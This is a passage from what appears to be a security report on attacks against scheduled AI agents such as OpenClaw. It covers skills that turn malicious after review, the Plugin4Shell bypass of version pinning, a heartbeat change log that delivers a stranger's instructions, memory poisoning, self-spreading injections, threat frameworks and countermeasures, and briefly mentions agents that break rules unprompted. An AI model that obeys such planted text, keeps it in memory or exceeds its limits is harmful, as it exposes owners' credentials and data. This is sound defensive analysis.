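Ordinary programs also update themselves and download packages, but only an agent might carry out instructions that somebody adds to a documentation page. A scheduled agent may do so before anyone has seen the edit. If it runs every 30 minutes, a change made at 11 p.m. can affect 16 runs before the owner checks at 7 a.m. Whoever made the change could also restore the harmless text before then.

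### A link that passed review

AIR, a security start-up, tested this weakness on real users in 2026. Its researchers Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo wrote a skill for building a promotional web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. According to The Hacker News (2026), they submitted it to a GitHub collection of 156 skills that had about 36,000 stars, which users give to projects they like. The skill was accepted after a few days, so it shared the collection's star count. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

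The skill contained no malicious code. It referred the agent to installation instructions on a website that appeared to be about Stitch but belonged to AIR. At first, the link led to the genuine Stitch documentation, and every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, rated the skill safe. After many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address.

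Those scanners examine the files in a skill, not the pages it links to. Following the link during the review wouldn't have helped, because the link still led to real documentation then. A scanner could have caught the change only by checking the page again after AIR replaced it.

*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) examines the traces the test left on GitHub, including the submission, its review and the skill itself. Hoppe argues that the skill's instructions would be good practice in an honest skill, since a guide to a new product should send the agent to the current documentation. Only the web address was wrong, and a reviewer would have had to know the real one to notice. In September, three months after AIR published its report, Hoppe found the skill still available in the collection.

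AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts, and that it could have taken full control of every one. AIR is the only source for these claims, and it counted the agents from messages its own script sent back. It also has a commercial interest in reporting a large number. The company sells a product that checks skills, plugins and tool servers, and it has raised $50 million (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*).

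There is better evidence for the method than for the numbers. Hoppe's examination confirms that the skill got into the collection, and Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) had already shown independently that several widely used scanners miss malicious skills. Anthropic's documentation also warned that skills that fetch outside pages are risky because the pages can change after someone has vetted the skill.

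### Clean copies that turned malicious

In AIR's test, only the page the skill linked to changed. In July 2026, a real attacker changed the skills themselves. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes the campaign, mainly on skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel. The attacker copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published them under a very similar name.

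| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2 | The attacker registers a look-alike web address and copies Paperclip's source code |
| July 5 | skills.sh shows the first installs, while the skills are still harmless |
| July 6 | The attacker adds malicious code elsewhere in the copied project |
| July 11 | The attacker adds malicious setup instructions to the skills |
| July 13 and 20 | The attacker publishes two malicious packages on PyPI |
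| August 1 | Zenity notices the skills on the registry's list of trending skills |
| August 2 | Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, remove them |

The setup instructions had the agent download and run a program that searched for credentials, such as cloud access keys and keys for logging in to other computers, and sent them to the attacker. These instructions were in a separate document that the agent would open only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. A reviewer who read only the skill's main file would have seen a description of ordinary work. Many legitimate skills are also split into several files so that the agent reads only what a task requires.

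The malicious skills remained available for about three weeks, while outsiders spotted the first PyPI package in under two hours and the second within one. PyPI still recorded downloads of both packages until July 26. One possible reason for the difference is that security companies have monitored PyPI for years. Another is that the packages contained the credential-stealing code itself, while the skills contained only instructions that led to it. It's unclear from the campaign which mattered more.

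TechRadar's figure of 1.7 million downloads is the number of installs that skills.sh had counted across the Paperclip copies by August 2. The registry counts installs rather than users, and Zenity reached the total by adding the counts for several skills that refer to one another and were once stored together. Several of these skills had counts close to 300,000, which suggests that many users installed the whole set at once. If every user had installed six skills, 1.7 million installs would represent about 280,000 sets, including some repeat or automated installs.

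The number of victims is smaller still, because an installed skill did no harm until an agent followed the setup instructions or ran the attacker's copy of Paperclip. Zenity doesn't know how many people the attack affected. It advises treating a machine as compromised if the malicious program ran on it, and otherwise as exposed and in need of investigation.

The harmless period helped the skills become popular, but most people who installed them probably never had a harmless version. On July 11, the day the skills became malicious, the registry's trending list showed 46,600 installs across six of them. Most of the 1.7 million installs therefore probably came later, when the malicious instructions were already present and could be found.

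Other parties confirmed some of Zenity's account. Amazon's Inspector service and the researcher Kamil Mańkowski reported the PyPI packages, and Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity. Removing the skills from the registry doesn't delete installed copies, so, as TechRadar notes, users have to remove those by hand. Zenity also found hundreds of package names that someone had reserved, apparently for future attacks, but the packages were still empty, so a reviewer would have had no code to check.

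### Plugin4Shell

The usual remedy for content that changes is version pinning. A marketplace reviews one version of a plugin and records which one, and the agent installs only that version. Most plugins are stored in Git, the version-control system behind GitHub. Git identifies each snapshot of a project by a commit hash, a 40-character string calculated from the snapshot's contents and history. Changing the code changes the hash, so a pinned plugin should stay the same even if its author later turns hostile.

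On September 17, 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* described a flaw that broke this guarantee in four leading coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned snapshot but never checked what they received. Git can confuse a commit hash with another kind of name, which the owner of a repository (a project's storage on a site such as GitHub) can choose. The owner could therefore make the agent install different code while reporting that it had installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI failed slightly differently, because it fetched the right code but could then put other code on the disk (Constantin, 2026).

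AIR describes the attack as "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to do anything. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. An attacker could therefore replace a plugin that the user installed long ago. Both products also offer scheduled runs, so the replacement code could presumably act for the first time in a run that nobody is watching.

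The attacker does need control of the plugin's repository, so they could be the original author, someone who has stolen the author's login, or someone who has taken over the repository in another way. In earlier research, AIR counted 925 skills hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents, but these are again the company's own figures. A pin is supposed to protect users in this situation by preventing whoever controls the repository from changing what users install.

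AIR told the vendors about the flaw in June. By September 21, they had responded as follows:

| Product | Vendor's response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had released no fix |
| Gemini CLI | Google won't fix it, because it is retiring the product and directing users to its Antigravity tool |

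The remedy is for the agent to check, after fetching the code, that the snapshot on disk matches the pin, and to stop if it doesn't. Constantin describes this as a one-line fix. A marketplace can't fully solve the problem, because the agent turns the pin into installed code. AIR says a marketplace could accept only plugins from hosts that forbid the misleading names, which in practice means GitHub. But this would exclude other hosts that the agents support, and it wouldn't protect Gemini CLI.

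The fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI are good evidence that the flaw was real in their products. AIR's statement that "millions of agents" were affected refers to agents that had the flaw, not to agents that were attacked. The attacks AIR described were its own proof-of-concept exploits.

### A heartbeat that applies a stranger's updates

*We Asked OpenClaw How to Hack It. It Gave Us the Blueprint*, by the security company Terra Security (screenshots dated March 2026), shows how a timer can make this problem worse. It starts with a harmless monitoring skill that the owner installs from GitHub. The setup instructions ask the owner to add one line to HEARTBEAT.md that tells the agent to follow the skill's routine at every heartbeat. In that routine, the agent checks the skill's repository for updates and applies any new procedures listed in the change log.

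Nothing in the skill is malicious at this point. Later, the attacker adds an entry to the change log with an instruction to send OpenClaw's settings file to an outside address. At the next heartbeat, the agent follows the routine, reads the updated log and sends the file.

OpenClaw had three defences that might have prevented this:

- **A warning label:** the harness marks text from web pages, emails and similar sources as untrusted. It doesn't mark files in the workspace, and the change log was a workspace file by the time the agent read it.
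- **Refusal at installation:** the model tends to refuse skills that contain clearly malicious instructions. This skill had none when the owner installed it.
- **Registry checks:** ClawHub moderates and scans skills. This one came directly from GitHub.

The malicious entry came from the internet but reached the model as a local file, with no label showing that a stranger had written it. If the agent had read the same sentence on a web page, the harness would have marked it as untrusted, though Maloyan and Namiot's small test suggested that such labels don't reliably stop a model from acting on malicious text.

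The timer makes the agent collect the new entry and act on it within half an hour by default. Without it, the entry would have no effect until the owner next asked the agent to use or update the skill, and the owner might then notice something odd. The attacker can also keep changing the instructions by editing the log. McCauley and colleagues achieved similar remote control through HEARTBEAT.md, but their attacker first had to get the agent to run a script that altered the file, whereas in Terra's version the owner adds the line deliberately.

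According to Terra, OpenClaw didn't accept that this was a trust-boundary vulnerability. It replied that HEARTBEAT.md and other workspace files are trusted by design, and that an owner who points HEARTBEAT.md at someone else's routine is choosing to trust that person. Terra answered that the owner approved the routine as installed, but the attacker controls what it becomes after an update. OpenClaw did agree that code scanners have more trouble detecting malicious prose than malicious code.

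OpenClaw is right that the owner permitted the routine, and a vendor can reasonably exclude from its threat model a third party the owner has chosen to trust. But the owner was probably thinking of the version they had just read. The line in HEARTBEAT.md can't limit the approval to that version, because it gives the agent the same instruction whatever the author later adds to the change log.

There is less evidence for this attack than for the other three. Terra shows the attack in screenshots but gives no success rate and mentions no independent replication. Its account of OpenClaw's reply suggests a dispute over whether the attack counts as a vulnerability, not whether it works. A line in HEARTBEAT.md that points to a stranger's routine could also survive an upgrade to a current version of OpenClaw, which imports the file into the new scheduled job.

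### What a version pin covers

A pin fixes the files it identifies, provided that the agent checks them. The table shows how this applies to different kinds of change.

| What changes after the review | Does a verified pin prevent the change from reaching the agent? |
|---|---|
| The author releases a new version | Yes, until someone moves the pin |
| A thief takes over the repository and changes the code | Yes, until someone moves the pin |
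| A web page that the skill links to | No, the pin fixes only the address |
| A tool server's replies | No, the server sends them afresh each time |
| A package that the skill's script downloads | Only if the skill also pins the package |
| Instructions that the agent fetches during a scheduled run | No, if the pin applies only at installation |

The third row describes AIR's test. Pinning that skill would have preserved its link, but the agent would still have read the new page there. The formatting skill's author could avoid the same problem by including the style guide in the skill's own files, which the pin would cover. This wouldn't work for a tool server's replies or for live information such as a weather forecast or the contents of a mailbox. A plugin can keep the server's address constant, but, in Red Hat's words, it still "trusts an endpoint on someone else's terms".

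Trusting a skill also means trusting the packages it loads. Suppose the owner pins the formatting skill, but its script loads a package without specifying a version, and that package loads two others. The maintainers of all three packages can still change what runs. Red Hat gives a similar example with GitHub Actions, which are automated jobs for building and testing software. If a project refers to someone else's action by the name of its main branch, every run uses whatever code is on that branch at the time.

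In Terra's demonstration, the owner could have installed a pinned version of the skill and still lost the settings file. The pinned routine includes a step to fetch updates, so the agent would be following reviewed instructions when it read the unreviewed ones. To prevent this, the harness would at least have to stop the agent from replacing the skill's files during a run, but the agent could still read the new instructions from somewhere else.

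A pin also preserves whatever the reviewer missed. The project surrounding the Paperclip copies had contained malicious code since July 6, although the skill documents themselves were harmless until July 11. Anyone who pinned the copies before July 11 would have kept the harmless documents, while later pins would have kept the malicious version. Most of the installs probably came after July 11, so pinning alone would have protected only a minority of the people who installed the skills.

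A pinned skill doesn't receive security fixes, and Li, Guo and colleagues found that many skills on ClawHub already include packages with publicly known flaws. Automatic updates would deliver the fixes, but also any malicious changes. An owner who wants the fixes without that risk has to review each new version before moving the pin, and that review needs to be better than the reviews that passed AIR's skill.

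## What published threat frameworks cover and omit

Reviewing each update before moving a pin deals with one threat. To find others, an owner can consult a published threat framework, which security teams use as a checklist of attacks. Five frameworks are relevant to background agents. One sorts threats by stage of attack, while others sort them by the attacker's aim, the kind of failure or the layer of software, so an attack can have its own entry in one framework and none in another.

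### The promptware kill chain

A kill chain is an ordered list of the steps in an attack, which a defender can try to interrupt at any point. Brodt and colleagues apply the idea to promptware, their term for text, images or audio that makes an application's language model behave like malware. They leave out ordinary software exploits in applications that happen to contain a model. Their chain has seven stages, shown here with the morning-inbox agent.

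| Stage | What the attacker gains | In the inbox example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | A place in the context window | The agent reads the fraudster's email |
| Privilege escalation | Actions the model would normally refuse | The email persuades the model to ignore a rule against sharing login codes |
| Reconnaissance | Knowledge of what the agent can reach | The email has the model look up its tools and connected accounts |
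| Persistence | Influence over later sessions | The agent saves a line in MEMORY.md |
| Command and control | The ability to send new orders | The saved line tells the agent to check a web page for instructions |
| Lateral movement | Access to other agents or programs | The agent copies the text into emails to the owner's contacts |
| Actions on objective | The result the attacker wanted | The agent forwards a document |

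In this chain, reconnaissance comes after entry, whereas ordinary hackers study a target before they break in. The order differs because the injected text can have the model examine the target. This suits an attacker who has planted text on a web page and doesn't know which product will read it. Most attackers skip this stage and write their text for one known application. Brodt and colleagues accept that attackers can skip, merge or reorder stages, and offer the chain as an aid to thinking, not a strict classification.

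### Why remote control needs persistence

For command and control, the attacker's text has to persist, because otherwise nothing remains in the agent to receive the next order. The application also has to fetch outside content, because the attacker has no other way to reach the application.

A demonstration against ChatGPT in October 2024 met both. A web page planted a memory that told ChatGPT to keep fetching commands from GitHub pages, which the attacker could edit to change the commands. HEARTBEAT.md served the same purpose in McCauley and colleagues' attack on OpenClaw.

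Brodt and colleagues found only one other case of remote control through prompts alone: Reprompt, a January 2026 attack on Microsoft Copilot. In several other incidents, the injection ran a program on the victim's machine, and conventional malware carried out the rest of the attack.

Reprompt doesn't fit the chain neatly, because its control of Copilot lasted for only one session, while Brodt and colleagues define persistence as lasting across sessions. The case suggests that a long enough session can serve the same purpose as a memory file. If an agent's heartbeat shares the owner's main conversation and that session stays open all day, an attacker might control the agent all day without writing to any file.

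### How an attack spreads between agents

Lateral movement can happen on one machine. A compromised agent may contaminate the context of the program that coordinates several agents, and that program then starts another agent. An agent may also have permission to open other applications. In a 2025 demonstration against Google Assistant, a calendar invitation led to control of smart-home devices and covert surveillance through Zoom.

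An attack can also copy itself between machines. Morris II, a worm that researchers built in March 2024, targeted assistants that draft email. The assistant stored the hostile message with the rest of the mail, retrieved it later while writing a reply, and copied its instructions into the reply. The recipient's assistant could then do the same. AgentHopper, from December 2025, spread between coding agents through Git repositories.

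Some applications pass text along even when the text contains no instruction to copy it. In a demonstration called AgentFlayer, hostile text in a ticket on the project tracker Jira reached the coding tool Cursor, which then leaked credentials. Any agent that reads another system's output is vulnerable to this kind of attack.

Brodt and colleagues point out that an injection that spreads has many victims instead of one, but they don't estimate whether an outbreak would grow. Suppose an infected agent emails *n* contacts, a share *q* of them have an agent that reads mail automatically, and the injection works on a share *p* of those agents. Each infection then causes *nqp* new ones on average, and the outbreak grows only if that number is above 1. With 50 contacts and *q* at 10%, the outbreak dies out if the injection works on 2% of those agents (*nqp* = 0.1) and grows if it works on 40% (*nqp*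 = 2).

Timers affect how fast the text spreads. Two agents that check mail every 30 minutes could pass it on while both owners sleep. An agent that can't send mail can't pass the text on by email, which is another advantage of the restricted reader agent that OpenClaw recommends for Gmail.

### Counting the 36 incidents

Brodt and colleagues marked which stages each of 36 incidents and studies reached, from February 2023 to January 2026.

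| Period | Incidents | Two stages | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 3 | 11 | 13 | 9 |

Twenty-two of the 36 incidents reached four or more stages, and counting them individually gives the same total. The paper's abstract gives the number as "at least twenty-one", and its introduction gives it as "at least fifteen". Fifteen is the subtotal for the last period. Twenty-one may be a mistake, since it is also the number of incidents in that period. Removing Reprompt's mark for persistence would not change the total of 22, because Reprompt would drop from five stages to four.

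Most of the growth comes from two stages, persistence and lateral movement. By a count of the individual entries, persistence appeared in 17 incidents and lateral movement in 11, while command and control appeared in only 2 and reconnaissance in 1. No incident reached more than five stages.

Attack chains grew longer over these three years partly because products gained memory and tools, which gave attackers more to work with. Researchers may also have looked for longer chains because those make better papers. The sample consists of prominent cases, many of them demonstrations. A longer chain doesn't necessarily do more damage. In November 2024, someone used a three-stage attack to persuade an AI agent called Freysa to hand over about $47,000 in cryptocurrency.

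None of the 36 incidents involved OpenClaw. The chain does not record what starts the later run. A planted memory that takes effect when the owner makes a request and a planted job that runs at 3 a.m. both count as persistence.

### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE (2026), a non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its structure comes from MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary hacking. A tactic is an attacker's goal at some point in the attack, such as initial access or persistence, and a technique is a way of achieving it. MITRE links techniques to case studies and to countermeasures, called mitigations.

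In February 2026, MITRE published an investigation of OpenClaw based on four cases from the preceding two weeks:

- A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet, took credentials from them and gained full control inside the container where the agent ran.
- Researchers published a poisoned skill and exploited weaknesses in the registry to give it more than 4,000 downloads in an hour.
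- A researcher showed that one click on a malicious link could change OpenClaw's settings, switch off confirmations and run commands on the victim's machine.
- McCauley and colleagues turned an agent into a remotely controlled implant through a web page.

In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) explains that the team wanted to find "chokepoint" techniques, which many attack paths share, so that blocking one would stop several attacks. The most common were direct and indirect injection, getting the agent to call its tools, and changing the agent's configuration. This result rests on only four cases, all produced by researchers, so it shows which routes researchers found first. MITRE listed the mitigation for configuration changes as still under investigation.

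MITRE counted seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw" but found that people had already demonstrated or used all the techniques elsewhere, so "new" probably means new to the catalogue.

For persistence, the investigation lists AI Agent Context Poisoning, with separate versions for memory and for the current conversation thread. MITRE notes that OpenClaw stores text from web pages, users and skills in the same way, without recording how much to trust each. But the investigation lists no technique for schedules. Its summary of the fourth case mentions malicious instructions in "future system prompts" but omits that McCauley and colleagues put them in HEARTBEAT.md, so a reader wouldn't learn that a timer ran them.

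### The OWASP list

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common web vulnerabilities, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. It sorts threats by what goes wrong.

| Entry | What it covers |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An outsider redirects what the agent is trying to do |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way |
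| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Someone exploits the agent's credentials or permissions |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A third-party component is malicious or compromised |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent runs code that nobody meant it to run |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Corrupted information influences the agent's later behaviour |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges or alters messages between agents |
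| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person trusts the agent too readily |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its intended purpose |

These categories overlap. The emailed tip about a daily health check could go under ASI01, ASI06 or ASI09, depending on whether the focus is the agent, its memory or the owner who asked for the job. The list is broad enough that few attacks fall outside it, but this also makes it not very precise. An owner who reads "Memory and Context Poisoning" knows to worry about MEMORY.md but might not think to open the list of scheduled jobs.

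The security company Palo Alto Networks applied the list to OpenClaw within days of the agent's rise. Its *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) describes a "full spectrum failure" across all ten risks. That is too strong, because the row on communication between agents in the company's table concerns only what future versions might do. The table's ten labels, such as "Agent Memory Poisoning", also differ from OWASP's titles.

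Several descriptions in that table reappear word for word in MITRE's investigation, published eleven days later, so the two shouldn't count as independent findings about OpenClaw's memory.

Palo Alto Networks also proposes adding persistent memory to Willison's lethal trifecta as a fourth element. An attacker could split an instruction into pieces that look harmless separately, have the agent save them at different times, and rely on it to combine them later. A filter that checks one message at a time would probably miss the attack. The company describes this possibility without testing it.

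### MAESTRO

The Cloud Security Alliance's MAESTRO framework divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem. In *OpenClaw Threat Model*, Huang (2026) worked through OpenClaw's source code layer by layer and listed 39 threats, rating 11 critical, 12 high, 13 medium and 3 low.

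The method's main advantage is that it ties most threats to a particular file or folder, so a developer knows where to start. It also finds mundane problems that the attack-centred frameworks tend to miss, such as logs that contain passwords, or a security audit that fails silently and leaves the owner falsely reassured.

Its weakness is that one attack can appear in several layers. A malicious skill appears in the data layer as code injection, rated critical, and in the ecosystem layer as registry poisoning, rated only medium. The medium rating is surprising because Huang published it nearly three weeks after Koi Security disclosed the ClawHavoc campaign. Huang partly makes up for this weakness with an example that crosses layers, in which an attacker breaks into the Gateway, poisons the conversation history, uses that to control sub-agents, and has them message other agents.

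Huang covers poisoned memory and mentions that it could spread misinformation. His entry is about the vector store, a database that finds stored text by similarity of meaning, not about plain files like MEMORY.md. He has no entry for heartbeats or scheduled jobs. His closest entry, rated medium, is that "automated sessions" have no formal proof of identity, which makes their actions hard to trace.

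### OpenClaw's own threat model

The OpenClaw community writes its own threat model and sorts it by ATLAS tactics. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, still marked as a draft, lists 22 threats and draws five trust boundaries:

- Channel access: who may message the agent.
- Session isolation: which conversation a message belongs to.
- Tool execution: where commands run and which tools the agent may use.
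- External content: web pages and emails, which the harness wraps in tags with a security notice.
- Supply chain: what ClawHub checks before it distributes a skill.

The fraudster's email also crossed five boundaries, but two of them are missing here: the step from a session into memory and on to the next session, and the summary that the owner reads and believes. OpenClaw's session isolation separates conversations by agent, channel and sender, but it doesn't separate one day's run from the next.

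OpenClaw's documentation is also inconsistent about the third boundary. The threat model shows commands running in a sandbox by default. An earlier version of the *Security Policy* has sandboxing off by default, and the *Security trust model* describes a default in which commands run on the owner's machine without an approval prompt. An owner who hasn't checked the settings should assume this boundary isn't there.

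OpenClaw's *Persistence (AML.TA0006)* category contains three threats. An attacker may publish a malicious skill, take over a popular skill and release a malicious update, or tamper with the agent's configuration. OpenClaw rates the remaining risk as high for the two skill threats because no sandbox separates an installed skill from the agent's own privileges. Building such a sandbox is among the recommendations that OpenClaw ranks as immediate.

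The persistence page lists neither memory files nor schedule entries. Its closest entry is configuration tampering, which OpenClaw rates as a medium risk because the attacker needs local access to the machine. But the attackers in Xie and colleagues' tests and in CarryoverBench did not need local access, because the agent wrote the file for them.

OpenClaw has recognised this problem for its settings. A high-severity advisory on GitHub (2026) describes a flaw that let the model make lasting changes to the configuration. The fix lets the model change only a narrow set of options, a check the advisory calls a "model-to-operator boundary". The same reasoning seems to apply when the model writes a line in MEMORY.md or schedules a new job, since later runs will rely on what it changed.

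### The dispute over injection reports

OpenClaw's maintainers close a security report without action if it shows only that injected text misled the model. To count as a vulnerability, the attack must also get past tool policy, authentication or a sandbox. For example, they would close a report that an email led the inbox agent to forward a document if the owner had given the agent permission to send mail. If the email made the agent use a tool the owner had blocked, that would be a vulnerability.

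OpenClaw's maintainers acknowledge that prompt injection is dangerous. The project's *Prompt injection* warns that any untrusted content the agent reads can carry hostile instructions, even if only the owner can message it. Jamieson O'Reilly, who is responsible for security at OpenClaw, calls injection "a systemic vulnerability that is far bigger than OpenClaw" in VentureBeat's *OpenClaw can bypass your EDR, DLP and IAM*. The maintainers assume that an attacker can manipulate the model, so they want owners to decide who can talk to the agent, then limit where it can act, and rely on the model last. On this view, a report that an email manipulated the model repeats an assumption the design already makes.

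The scope rules also have a practical purpose. In a post on the OpenClaw blog, Steinberger describes them as a triage tool that gives maintainers "something concrete to point at" when they reject a bad report. He counts 1,309 security advisories between January 10 and April 30, 2026, or about twelve a day. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. They closed 95 of the 109 reports marked critical.

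Critics say the rule leaves out the main danger. Palo Alto Networks argues that OpenClaw has no enforceable boundary between untrusted content and the model's use of powerful tools. If that is right, an attack can go from a web page to a shell command without crossing any boundary the maintainers recognise. Reports of such attacks would not qualify under the rule, so weaker default separation would mean fewer qualifying reports.

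Another complaint concerns how the maintainers apply the rule. In *OpenClaw MEDIA*, Gong (2026) reported that an ordinary member of a group chat could get the agent to post private files from the owner's machine, including access keys. The attack worked even when the owner had denied the agent every tool, because OpenClaw attached the files after the model replied, when no tool policy applied. According to Gong, Steinberger committed a fix the next day, and the maintainers then closed the report as out of scope without telling him about the fix.

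This is one side's account, but if it is accurate, the report met OpenClaw's own test because the attack got around tool policy. The owner had chosen to let group members talk to the agent but had taken away their share of its authority, so the maintainers would have a weak case if they replied that anyone who can message an agent shares its authority.

OpenClaw's maintainers accept some reports that begin with prompt injection. Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* describes how instructions hidden from the victim in messages led the agent to run the attacker's code. In version 2026.4.23, OpenClaw fixed the way its harness passed those messages to the model, though injection is still possible.

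Steinberger also objects to tests that use unrealistic settings. In *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He complains that they disabled guardrails, gave the agents broad shell access and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what users normally get. His point about guardrails is fair, and he notes that the paper has since acknowledged it, but his point about sandboxing is less fair given OpenClaw's own documented defaults.

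The way OpenClaw presents its security programme can mislead owners. The programme's page states that "Nothing is out of scope", meaning that it covers every component, from the phone apps to ClawHub, but the rules for reports exclude a good deal.

Excluding injection-only reports is a defensible way to sort submissions, because OpenClaw's maintainers can't write a patch that makes a model immune to prompt injection, and they had hundreds of worthless reports to get through. But the exclusion works badly for stored injection. The earlier policy treats memory files as trusted, on the grounds that anyone who can edit them has already crossed the operator boundary. Yet the model edits those files every day, and the same policy states that the model "is not a trusted principal". A report of an injection stored this way would probably be rejected as injection-only.

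### Six cases against five frameworks

The table compares the five frameworks on six cases. A case is "named" if an entry describes it, "implied" if an entry is broad enough to include it, and "absent" if no entry fits. The MITRE column covers the February 2026 investigation, the MAESTRO column covers Huang's analysis, and the OpenClaw column covers the threat model's index and persistence page.

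| Case | Kill chain | MITRE | OWASP | MAESTRO | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-session injection | Named: initial access | Named: indirect prompt injection | Named: ASI01 | Named: LM-001, AF-001 | Named: T-EXEC-002 |
| Stored injection | Named: persistence | Named: context poisoning (memory) | Named: ASI06 | Named: DO-005 | Absent |
| Planted schedule entry | Implied: persistence | Implied: triggered prompt injection | Implied: ASI01, ASI06 | Absent (nearest is SC-006) | Absent |
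| Background misinformation | Absent | Implied: context poisoning (memory) | Implied: ASI06 | Implied: DO-005 | Absent |
| Skill changed after review | Implied: initial access, command and control | Implied: supply-chain compromise | Implied: ASI04 | Implied: AE-002 | Named: T-PERSIST-002, for new versions |
| Agent misbehaves unprompted | Absent | Absent | Named: ASI10 | Implied: AE-004 | Absent |

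Some of these marks are judgement calls. MAESTRO's AE-004 covers only one kind of agent misbehaviour, in which sub-agents collude to get around security controls. Background misinformation is marked absent from the kill chain because Brodt and colleagues define persistence as the survival of malicious instructions, and a false claim about a software version isn't an instruction. A looser reading of "instructions" could justify marking it as implied.

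OpenClaw's framework is the only one with an entry for a skill that turns malicious later, but the entry covers only part of the problem. ClawHub rescans a skill when its author releases a new version, but such a scan would have missed the change in AIR's test, which affected only a linked page.

All five frameworks cover same-session injection. None lists planted schedule entries or misinformation read in the background, the two cases that depend most on an agent running while its owner is away. A list sorted by attacker goals or faulty components can easily omit timers, because a timer is neither.

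A threat framework could list scheduled jobs as a separate place for an attack to persist, as Maloyan and Namiot do in their classification of sleeper channels. Treating a schedule entry as another kind of persistent state may be enough for classification, but the difference matters in practice to an owner. A planted job needs no request to set it off, and deleting a suspicious line from MEMORY.md doesn't affect a job stored in the Gateway's database.

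The omissions in the last row have a different cause. The kill chain, ATLAS and OpenClaw's model all describe adversaries, but an agent that breaks a rule to finish its task has no adversary behind it. Adding an entry for this case to these frameworks would change their purpose. OWASP's list covers risks of any origin, so it can include rogue agents.

### Missing likelihoods

A framework can list a threat without indicating how likely it is. An owner working from a complete list without likelihoods will check everything but can't tell what to do first. A missing category causes a different problem, because an owner whose list has no entry for schedules may never check them.

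Huang rates the severity of each of his 39 threats, but not its likelihood. MITRE uses maturity as a stand-in for likelihood, and marks whether researchers have demonstrated a technique or attackers have used it. It marks memory poisoning as "demonstrated" and supply-chain compromise through skills as "realized". However, a technique that one criminal has tried once gets the same "realized" mark as one used in a campaign with more than a thousand malicious skills.

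OpenClaw is the only one of the five to estimate likelihood. It rates 13 of its 22 threats as low, medium or high. The other nine, including configuration tampering, have no rating. OpenClaw doesn't explain how the ratings were chosen.

Estimating the likelihood of a successful attack requires knowing how often attackers try it and how often it works. XSPI-Bench and CarryoverBench provide partial data on success rates for stored injections and planted heartbeat tasks, but nobody has published a comparable count of how many owners receive such attacks. For malicious skills, researchers have counted how many are in the registry but know much less about how many agents have run one.

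Even a rough risk rating affects what gets fixed. OpenClaw rates a poisoned skill update as low likelihood and medium risk overall, but its persistence page rates the remaining risk as high because automatic updates may deliver a malicious version before the review is finished. If AIR's count of hijacked skills is roughly right, the low likelihood rating also looks doubtful. Based on the lower risk rating, OpenClaw places update signing and version pinning in the third tier of its recommendations, behind a limit on how many messages each sender can send.

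## Controls for memory, schedules and third-party code

An owner has to choose controls for particular threats. For example, limiting how many messages each sender can send doesn't protect against a malicious skill, nor do signed updates against a fraudster's email. Most controls also make the agent less useful or give the owner more work.

| Threat | Control | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Injection within a session | Model training, and fewer tools in sessions that read outside text | Some tasks become impossible |
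| Injection stored in memory | Source labels that stay with saved text | More actions need approval |
| Planted schedule entry | Owner approval of schedule changes | The agent can't set up jobs alone |
| False information read in the background | A separate session for background work | The agent can't draw on the owner's conversation |
| Malicious skill | Analysis before installation, and a sandbox | False alarms, and skills that stop working |
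| Skill that changes after review | Signed and pinned versions | Security fixes arrive late |
| Agent that breaks rules unprompted | Limits enforced outside the model | Some work stays unfinished |

### Training the model and limiting the agent

Training a model to resist injection protects it wherever it reads outside text. The owner doesn't have to write any rules, and the agent keeps all its tools. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo's easiest tasks from 4.24% to 0%. The model also completed more user tasks under attack, 28.2% instead of 24.9%. The percentages fit a sample of 330 runs, with 14 successful attacks before fine-tuning and none after. Even if those runs were independent, the true rate after fine-tuning could still be almost 1%.

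That remaining uncertainty is the main reason to limit the agent's permissions as well as train it. Training lowers the success rate of attacks, but an attacker who adapts or keeps trying can raise it again. An agent without permission to send mail can't send it, however persuasive the fraudster's message is. The limit also applies after the model is replaced and when the agent breaks a rule with no attacker involved.

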